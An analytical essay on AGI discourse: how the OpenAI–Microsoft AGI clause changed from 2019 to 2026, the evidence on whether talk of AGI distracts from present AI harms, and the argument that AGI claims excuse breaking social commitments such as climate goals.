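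A company that wanted people to take its forecasts seriously could publish a definition of AGI, a date, a probability and what would change its mind, and then keep the definition fixed. In 2011, Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which includes at least a date and a probability. That deadline has not passed, and a single result would not show whether 50% was right. But a record of twenty such forecasts, each with its terms fixed in advance, would show how well he understood the subject.

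## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force, so the companies had to agree in writing on what it meant. Under the AGI clause, a collective name for terms that changed several times, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies announced the 2019, 2025 and 2026 versions themselves, while the 2023 version is known from press reports about documents OpenAI gave its investors.

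| Version | Who could declare AGI | What a declaration changed | Who gained from an early one | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access | OpenAI | Microsoft |
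| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Microsoft lost its revenue share, its exclusivity and its access to research methods, but kept the models until 2032 | Mainly OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft |
| April 2026 | No formal process in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms | Neither | Neither |

### The exception in the 2019 licence

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Microsoft (2019) said the partnership would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence", but its licence did not cover AGI. In a post by Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product would change its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to fund the work on AGI so that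 OpenAI could fulfil its mission.

The clause's stated purpose was to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The exception meant that the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would decide who could use an AGI, whatever the company had already sold to investors.

Brockman's post described an AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, and stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, by performance at economically valuable work. The two definitions are not equivalent, because a system could do better than most bookkeepers and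 call-centre staff without being a world expert in anything.

The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the exception, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Court documents collected by GeekWire fit this account. In early 2018 the head of Microsoft's AI research wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had not seen "any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to make its money mainly by selling OpenAI cloud computing. She also wrote that the cap on investors' profits, the other safeguard for the mission, was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

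Microsoft also got a safeguard, an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85% of the money from the company's limited partners. The veto became important six years later.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the two companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI. The Information revealed it in December 2024, and TechCrunch summarised the report. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable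 work and also be able to earn that amount.

The figure came from the cap on investors' profits, not from research on intelligence. It was also close to the $92 billion return that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set as a target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The test therefore made it unlikely that Microsoft would lose access before its investment had paid off. OpenAI was losing money when the report appeared and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

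The test has a reasonable defence. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, investors received a capped return and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest, so a threshold equal to that return marks the point at which investors have no further claim. The columnist Matt Levine had joked about such a handover in 2023, imagining a board that built a benign superintelligence, sent the investors a cheque and said goodbye.

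But the defence works badly for the danger the exception was supposed to address. If OpenAI had built a system that could do most scientific research but cost too much to run for anyone to profit from it, the nonprofit would have had good reason to control who used it. Under the reported test, Microsoft's licence would still have covered that system.

Even the profit test left room for judgment. The Information's wording requires only the ability to earn $100 billion, which has to be forecast, whereas an accountant can check actual earnings. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* reports a stricter version, in which a model counts as AGI once it generates the profit. OpenAI's board could have declared AGI much earlier under The Information's wording.

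### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 Microsoft had stopped treating AGI as a fantasy. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, summarising reports by Ars Technica and The Wall Street Journal, describes acrimonious negotiations in which the companies could not agree on what the term meant. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had in February called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Altman also disparaged the term in August, while billions of dollars still depended on it, as The Decoder points out.

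OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft, in turn, could block the corporate restructuring OpenAI wanted. Declaring AGI would also have been risky for OpenAI, since it would have meant a fight with its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. OpenAI never made the declaration, and the clause was apparently more useful to it as a threat.

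### October 2025: verification by an expert panel

The companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and in return received a stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and much better protection against an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any such declaration.

The panel could reject OpenAI's claim to have built an AGI, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to step in if OpenAI built one and did not say so. The announcement also did not say who would sit on the panel or which definition of AGI its members would use.

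A verified declaration of AGI would have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and of its right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, otherwise due to last until 2030, would also have ended. OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%.

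Because of the revenue share alone, billions of dollars could depend on the date of an AGI declaration. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion, for example, a year's delay in the panel's verdict would have brought Microsoft 20% of that, or $10 billion. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, so it would in effect have borne $2.7 billion of the payment itself, and its net gain would have been $7.3 billion before tax.

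One term gave Microsoft a small reason to want AGI declared early. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, but any models it built for this with OpenAI's technology before a declaration had to stay within limits on computing power. These limits were far above the size of the leading models of the time, so they probably mattered much less than the money.

### April 2026: payments without a trigger

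In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

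The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, a software developer who traced the clause through OpenAI's website, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did The Verge. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed. The announcement does not specify whether a declaration of AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said at the launch that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

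Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and the launch, and rightly warns that the order of events does not establish a motive. The amendment removed one motive for the claim, since OpenAI could no longer save money by announcing AGI. It also greatly lowered the stakes of making the claim. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent Astra to the panel, with billions of dollars depending on the result, but in September Brockman could offer a personal opinion.

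The amendment therefore also ended a rare arrangement for outsiders to check a company's claim to have built AGI. The effectiveness of that check would have depended on the panel's unpublished definition and on whether its members were independent of two companies with so much at stake.

### What protects the original purpose now

The clause had lost its public purpose before April 2026. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights through 2032 to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not describe. After that, declaring AGI could cost Microsoft money and end its exclusivity, but could no longer keep an AGI out of Microsoft's products.

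The main remaining protection is the nonprofit's control of the company. In May 2025, under pressure from regulators and critics, OpenAI dropped a plan to convert fully to a for-profit business and chose a structure that left the nonprofit's board in charge, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025). The board can still decide whether to release a dangerous model, but it will have trouble withholding a finished one from Microsoft while the licence lasts, unless the guardrails allow it.

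Nonprofit control has failed under pressure before. The board fired Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, and within five days he was back with a new board. Microsoft had no seat on it, but the messages in GeekWire's account show Altman asking Nadella and his colleagues about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Microsoft's chief technology officer gave another a "strong strong no". The board they were discussing had the power to declare AGI, and Microsoft would lose the most if it did.

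Courts also offer protection, because a charity's promises can be legally binding. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, and the judge told the jury that the case was about that, not the safety risks of AI. The Information notes that she barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. A promise to run an organisation for the public benefit is easier to bring before a court than one that takes effect only at AGI, because nobody has to prove first that AGI exists.

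The new terms may even serve OpenAI's mission better in one respect. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can offer its models through any cloud company, and an AGI sold by several companies might benefit more people than one sold only by Microsoft.

### Self-interest and ordinary drafting

The definition of AGI changed with the interests of the two companies. In 2019, when AGI seemed remote, both accepted a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter. Once Microsoft had much more money at risk, the threshold rose to the sum OpenAI's investors could claim, reportedly $100 billion. When OpenAI seemed ready to use the clause, Microsoft obtained a panel to check any claim that AGI had been reached. None of these changes followed a discovery about intelligence. This is the best-documented example for critics who say that companies define AGI to suit themselves, although the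 most striking part, the $100 billion test, still rests largely on one news organisation's account of private documents.

The clause's removal also has an ordinary explanation. A contract has to specify what the parties owe each other, and this one tied very large payments to a word that neither chief executive thought much of. A company that might want to sell shares to the public has even more reason to remove such a clause, and Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI confirmed a confidential filing for a listing that June. OpenAI said the amendment would bring "flexibility" and "certainty".

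Competition between cloud companies probably mattered too. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the related cloud deal. OpenAI needed to sell its models through Amazon, but its old exclusivity terms with Microsoft made that difficult. The companies could have solved this problem without changing the AGI trigger, but the problem gave them a reason to reopen the contract.

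The vagueness of "AGI" helps explain why OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the term, but it does less to explain why they also dropped the protection tied to it. They could have excluded models with specific dangerous abilities from Microsoft's licence, or let the nonprofit's board withhold a model after an outside safety review. Both options would have needed careful drafting, but the companies could write a measurable limit when they wanted one. Their October agreement set thresholds of computing power for Microsoft's own attempts at AGI.

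## Whether talk of AGI draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim is that talk of AGI and its dangers reduces attention to present harms. It concerns people outside the industry, such as a warehouse worker whose pace is set by software, whereas the dispute over the AGI clause mostly concerned two companies and their investors.

The claim is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. The best-known version is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, whose editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to that editorial.

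People who make the claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Individuals worry less about present harms once they have heard about AGI. Experiments can test this.
- Journalists and lawmakers take up present harms less often. Testing this requires counts of articles, hearings and laws over time.
- Money and researchers move away from present harms. Testing this requires funding records, and some idea of what the funders and researchers would otherwise have chosen.

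The last two are hard to test because a topic can lose attention without any visible fall. A newspaper that ran ten stories a month about biased software both before and after the excitement over AGI began might have run fifteen without it.

### The critics' case

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that AGI gets "outsized attention". They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now.

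Loi and colleagues object to the arithmetic longtermists use to compare future lives with present ones. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would count as saving 10,000 lives, and would outrank a project that protected 9,000 people today. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are experts' guesses, unlike the observed frequencies of a tossed coin, and that the sums leave out rights, which many people think no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. They argue that longtermists and people who work on present harms cannot simply divide the work between them, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

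This is a strong objection to that reasoning, but people can worry about AGI without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The 1% is still a guess, so the objection to relying on guessed probabilities still applies.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their current business. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2025, but OpenAI's pause in work on Astra the following summer suggests that concern about severe risks can cost a company money.

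James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, and calls the distraction "neither accidental nor benign". He describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices direct workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. He also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer psychological trauma from viewing images of abuse to train AI filters. In his account, talk of superintelligence makes ordinary reforms seem pointless, since there is little reason to reorganise the workplace if work will soon be obsolete.

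O'Sullivan's examples show that these people are neglected, but not that talk of AGI is the reason. Warehouse workers and content moderators already had poor protection when few lawmakers had heard of AGI, well before 2023. To show that talk of AGI draws attention from them, he would need evidence that their treatment got worse, or that a reform stalled, because officials had turned their attention to superintelligence.

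Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, agrees that AGI distorts policy, but he fears it will lead governments to overregulate, restricting a useful technology to prevent an imaginary disaster. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), his paper attributes fears of AGI to several fallacies, including the belief that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's and the habit of treating machines as human. The Journal of Cyber Policy published the paper in December 2025 with the subtitle *The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. AlgorithmWatch and O'Sullivan fear instead that governments will neglect real harms. Both could happen at once, but Mueller's position would lead a government to write fewer rules for AI, not more as AlgorithmWatch's would.

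### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not decide afterwards which results to present as predictions.

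The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI would or could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

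| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
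| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, since a researcher who runs many tests will find some apparent effects by luck.

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If this had distracted them from immediate risks, the seven changes in the lower part of the table should be negative, but six are positive. Only the increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. In that study, reading about extinction made people slightly more concerned about immediate risks too.

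The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but not with one as large as Study 2 found. Hoes and Gilardi call the results for impact mixed and conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction. In Study 3, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

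The most important of the experiments' several limits is that they did not test what happens when one story replaces another. They compared people who read headlines about extinction with people who read no headlines at all, which tests whether fear of extinction pushes out other worries. But when a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased software, its readers also miss the story about bias.

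Rating scales also let people rate every risk highly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. The participants came from an online panel in two rich countries and read five headlines in one sitting, which may be very unlike following the news for years. The reported effects are those of frightening headlines, so they don't show whether a promise that AGI will solve climate change makes people less worried about emissions, which is closer to Hanna and Bender's complaint.

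Even so, these large experiments tested for distraction directly and mostly found no sign of it. Critics who say that fear of AGI makes the public care less about present harms have no comparable evidence.

### Agendas in government and the news

Critics can reply that the public was never the main audience. A minister's adviser can change a government's priorities without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the Zurich experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

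This reply is fair, but it needs testing against evidence from institutions. Loi and colleagues offer one example from the US Senate. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, which has roots in effective altruism, placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's "AI Insight Forums" in 2023. The example shows that effective altruists had access to people who set the agenda, but not that they changed it, since most of the nine forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and only one was mainly about long-term risk.

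The critics have better evidence from Britain. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. O'Sullivan adds that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, focused on extreme and hypothetical risks. In February 2025 the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is a clear case of a public body setting aside a present harm, although the institute's priorities include cyberattacks and other crimes that people already commit with AI.

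The summit is weaker evidence of distraction than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits give more time to global warming than to air pollution. British lawmakers also knew about the critics' argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

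For the United States, O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but he says it put its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. Comparing the duties a law imposes is a better test than counting the subjects it mentions, because a law can mention a harm without doing much about it. However, President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Concern about extinction cannot explain that decision, since it ended the duties on large models as well as the civil rights provisions.

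Recent laws address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues note that he vetoed it partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. That year Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The European Union's AI Act covers present uses such as hiring and credit as well as systemic risks from the most capable models.

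These laws make it hard to argue that lawmakers have given up on present harms, but they don't show whether lawmakers would have done more without the talk of AGI. Answering that would take more than a handful of well-known laws, and neither side has systematically compared hearings and statutes before and after 2023.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that policymakers are acting on hype, and relies on the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. But the survey question was about scaling as a method, not about when AGI will arrive, so a policymaker could accept the result and still think that AGI might arrive soon by another route.

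Data on news and public interest are also limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches existential-risk themes, but this doesn't show whether it replaced other coverage. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on data that Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, gathered in late 2023. Grunewald estimated how Google searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for copyright fell modestly, by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4.

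Grunewald described this as weak evidence. His estimates assume that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and many people search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. The data also end in 2023, and they reflect the public's curiosity better than the priorities of editors or ministers.

### Money and researchers

Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The notes to the web version of their paper cite a 2023 blog post for the figure, so it doesn't include any funding from the two years before they published.

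More importantly, money spent on one cause would not necessarily have gone to another. Open Philanthropy also funded work on global health and farm animal welfare. If it had never worried about AI, much of the $336 million would probably have gone to causes like those. People could reasonably prefer that, but it would not have helped someone whose loan application an algorithm had unfairly rejected.

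Grunewald also looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after several months of headlines about extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR, Hanna's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

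These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, at least for well-known groups, but not a slower loss or a loss for smaller organisations. The grants might have been larger without the talk of extinction, although alarm about AI could just as easily have encouraged foundations to give more.

O'Sullivan claims more broadly that other approaches to AI "starve" as resources flow towards AGI. This combines two kinds of funding. Philanthropists and governments pay for research on the dangers of AGI, while investors pay much larger sums to build it. An investor who decided against OpenAI would probably buy shares in another company rather than pay for a trade union's audit of warehouse software.

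O'Sullivan's argument about people is more plausible. He says young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose superintelligence over present harms. Training someone to audit a large AI system takes years, and a researcher who spends the week on one problem cannot spend it on another. A count of doctoral theses or conference papers by subject could test his claim, but O'Sullivan doesn't provide one. The loss would be smaller if skills carry over from one problem to the other. A researcher who has learned to test whether a model deceives its users should find it easier to test whether it treats them unfairly.

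### Whether attention is fixed

Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are academic philosophers, set out the distraction argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, and it leads technology executives to dominate policy debates, companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

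They find most of the argument unsupported. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and it also made more people worry about AI. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy while usually playing down the risks of their products.

Some of the paper's evidence is thin. To show that companies don't concentrate on future risks, it cites Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". But any company would apologise for an embarrassing product, whatever it thought about AGI. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to ban superintelligence.

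Swoboda and colleagues' most useful point is that the amount of attention people give to AI's dangers is not always fixed. Someone who starts to worry about one danger may begin to ask about others, as participants in the first Zurich experiment apparently did. They accept that some trade-offs can remain. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

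*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay co-written by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, takes the opposite view. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Its main concern is problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics. *AI and the falling sky* also includes existential risks unrelated to AI among the subjects that lose attention, along with AI's present harms and possible benefits.

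The claim that talk of AGI distracts from present harms is most plausible for small groups with a fixed amount of time, such as committees, regulators and specialist research teams. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI, every day spent on extinction leaves one less for everything else. Attention to the news is also limited, but the competition there is much less direct, since a story about AGI might replace one about surveillance or one that has nothing to do with AI.

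Some work also addresses both present harms and the risks of AGI. The Hugging Face attack was a present harm and an example of the loss of control that safety researchers had long warned about, and better monitoring of AI agents would help with both. That monitoring wouldn't help content moderators, though, so people must still choose which problems to prioritize.

Even if talk of AGI were proven to distract from present harms, that would not show that the risk from AGI is unreal. If a hospital postpones operations to prepare for an epidemic, the delay harms its patients, but that harm is not evidence of whether the epidemic will come. Conversely, if the risk from AGI were negligible, time spent on it would be wasted even if no other cause suffered. Grunewald came to think that the real disagreement was about the size of the risks. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone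 who puts it at one in a million could agree on the facts about every hearing and grant, and still disagree about whether lawmakers had spent too much or too little time on extinction.

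## The argument that AGI claims excuse breaking the social contract

The social-contract charge differs from the distraction claim in being about obligations rather than attention. A minister who knows all about the emissions of data centres and discusses them every week can still decide to do nothing because they expect a future machine to clean them up.

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, usually imagined, that explains why people should obey a government and what it owes them in return. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau each described one. In everyday politics, people use the phrase more loosely for expectations such as getting schools, a pension and protection from dangerous products in return for working and paying taxes. Hanna and Bender seem to use it in this looser sense, but they don't define it or list what anyone owes.

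Here the social contract means the whole set of social commitments, which are obligations that institutions have already accepted. Anyone can check a single commitment, for example by finding out whether a government had a climate target and kept it, but there is no way to measure whether the whole contract is intact. The definition excludes rules that campaigners want but no legislature has adopted. A company that opposes such a rule may be wrong, but it has not broken a commitment.

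### The argument in steps

Hanna and Bender wrote a short opinion piece and did not set out their argument formally. A reconstruction needs at least five premises.

| Premise | Stated in the essay? |
|---|---|
| Institutions owe the public certain things now | Only implied, by the phrase "current social contract" |
| An AGI claim promises a benefit, or warns of a threat, so large that these obligations seem outweighed or pointless | Yes |
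| The claim is too vague for anyone to refute | Partly: the essay calls AGI a "vague signifier", but the reader must supply the step to "irrefutable" |
| A claim that outweighs everything and that no one can refute can excuse any breach | No |
| The people who make the claim gain from it | Yes: it helps them avoid accountability while they collect private and public money |

These premises show at most that someone could use AGI to excuse breaking any commitment. Hanna and Bender conclude that AGI claims "are a cover" for doing so, but that conclusion requires evidence about what particular people have done. They write that many people who focus on AGI want society to abandon all other scientific and socially beneficial pursuits, but they name no one who has said this. The people they go on to quote said other things, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's prediction that AI would "crash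 wages" and produce a "consumer cornucopia" of nearly free goods.

The premise that AGI is vague is also a problem for the argument. If a speaker can't say what AGI is or when it will come, listeners have a good reason not to give up a hospital for it. Vagueness helps explain why no one can disprove the excuse, but not why anyone would accept it. People who accept it may already want to be free of the commitment.

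AGI, or AI more generally, can serve as an excuse in four ways:

- **Offset:** the harm is acceptable now because AI will later repair it.
- **Replacement:** a public service can shrink because AI will do its work.
- **Exemption:** rules should not apply because they would slow the race to AGI.
- **Deferred compensation:** people who lose out now will get a share of the benefits later.

### Eric Schmidt and the climate goals

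Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is the main example of the offset form. His remarks at an American think tank in October 2024 were more guarded than Hanna and Bender's version, in which AGI will solve climate change. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, he listed ways to reduce data centres' energy use, such as better batteries, but said that AI's needs would swamp them all. Marcus's *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* transcribes a passage in which he admitted that these needs "will be a problem". He said that people would miss the climate goals anyway because "we are not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

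In that passage Schmidt spoke of AI, not AGI, and called his position a bet. But he argued for accepting a present harm in return for a future remedy, so the example fits the charge. Marcus also points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies.

Schmidt repeated the argument before Congress in April 2025, asking for energy in all forms, "renewable, nonrenewable, whatever" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). He expected American data centres to need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030; an average nuclear power plant supplies about one. He accepted that climate change was real, but said AI would help develop new materials and energy sources, so "the future will be so much cleaner and so much more efficient".

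Other people in the industry have made similar claims. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs AI could bring. OpenAI (2025) claimed more modestly, in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, that building more AI capacity would make energy generation more efficient. That claim is easier to test because a grid operator can measure how much fuel is saved.

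Schmidt no longer ran Google and held no public office, so he had no climate commitment of his own to break. But the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had already summarised Schmidt's argument in his opening statement. Guthrie had power over energy law, and the argument gave him a way to support more generation of every kind without denying climate change. It may not have changed his mind, since he could have wanted more energy without it.

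### The offset calculation for one data centre

The offset argument is a calculation that hypothetical numbers can illustrate. Suppose a company builds a one-gigawatt data centre and runs it on natural gas for 15 years. If the gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the total is about 53 million tonnes. Suppose also there is a 10% chance of an AI breakthrough that would prevent 500 billion tonnes of emissions, roughly twelve years' worth at the current global rate.

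The tempting calculation multiplies 10% by 500 billion. The answer is 50 billion tonnes, about 950 times what the data centre emits, so building it looks like an easy decision. But the same calculation would approve a data centre that used all its electricity to generate spam. The 10% is the chance that AI as a whole will produce the breakthrough, and some of that chance exists whether or not the company builds here. As with the cost of the Stargate project, only the added probability counts, so the offset works only if

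Δp × B > E

where Δp is this data centre's addition to the probability, B is the emissions the breakthrough would prevent, and E is what the data centre emits.

| Effect on the chance of a breakthrough | Expected saving, million tonnes | Result after subtracting 53 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 0 | 53 million worse |
| 10% to 10.001% | 5 | 48 million worse |
| 10% to 10.01% | 50 | 3 million worse |
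| 10% to 10.1% | 500 | 447 million better |

The break-even point is an increase of about 0.0105 percentage points, or one chance in 9,500. That is low enough that the emissions alone are not grounds to dismiss Schmidt's argument. If the 96 gigawatts he expected by 2030 produced the whole 10% in equal shares, each gigawatt would add about 0.1 points, well above the break-even point. If the breakthrough depends on a few research laboratories and this data centre is mostly used to generate marketing emails, it may add nothing. In that case, the breakthrough could not justify the data centre, however large its benefit.

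If Δp is even slightly above zero, however, a large enough B will justify any project. For a data centre that raised the chance by only one in a billion, B would have to be about 53 quadrillion tonnes, more than a million years of current emissions. No climate remedy could save that much, because people will never emit it. To justify the data centre, a supporter would have to add other benefits with no obvious upper limit, such as cures for disease, universal abundance or the welfare of distant generations. One defence against the argument is therefore to insist on comparing a project's emissions only with the emissions it might prevent.

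The calculation so far favours Schmidt in two ways. First, it assumes that an invention would be enough. The AI Now Institute objects that dealing with climate change also takes political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. Schmidt's own remark supports this objection, because people too badly organised to meet their climate goals may also be too badly organised to build what an AI invents. If the chance that countries would use the invention widely is one in ten, the break-even point rises tenfold, to about 0.1 percentage points. Schmidt could reply that a cheap enough source of energy would spread without much organisation, as solar panels have started to do.

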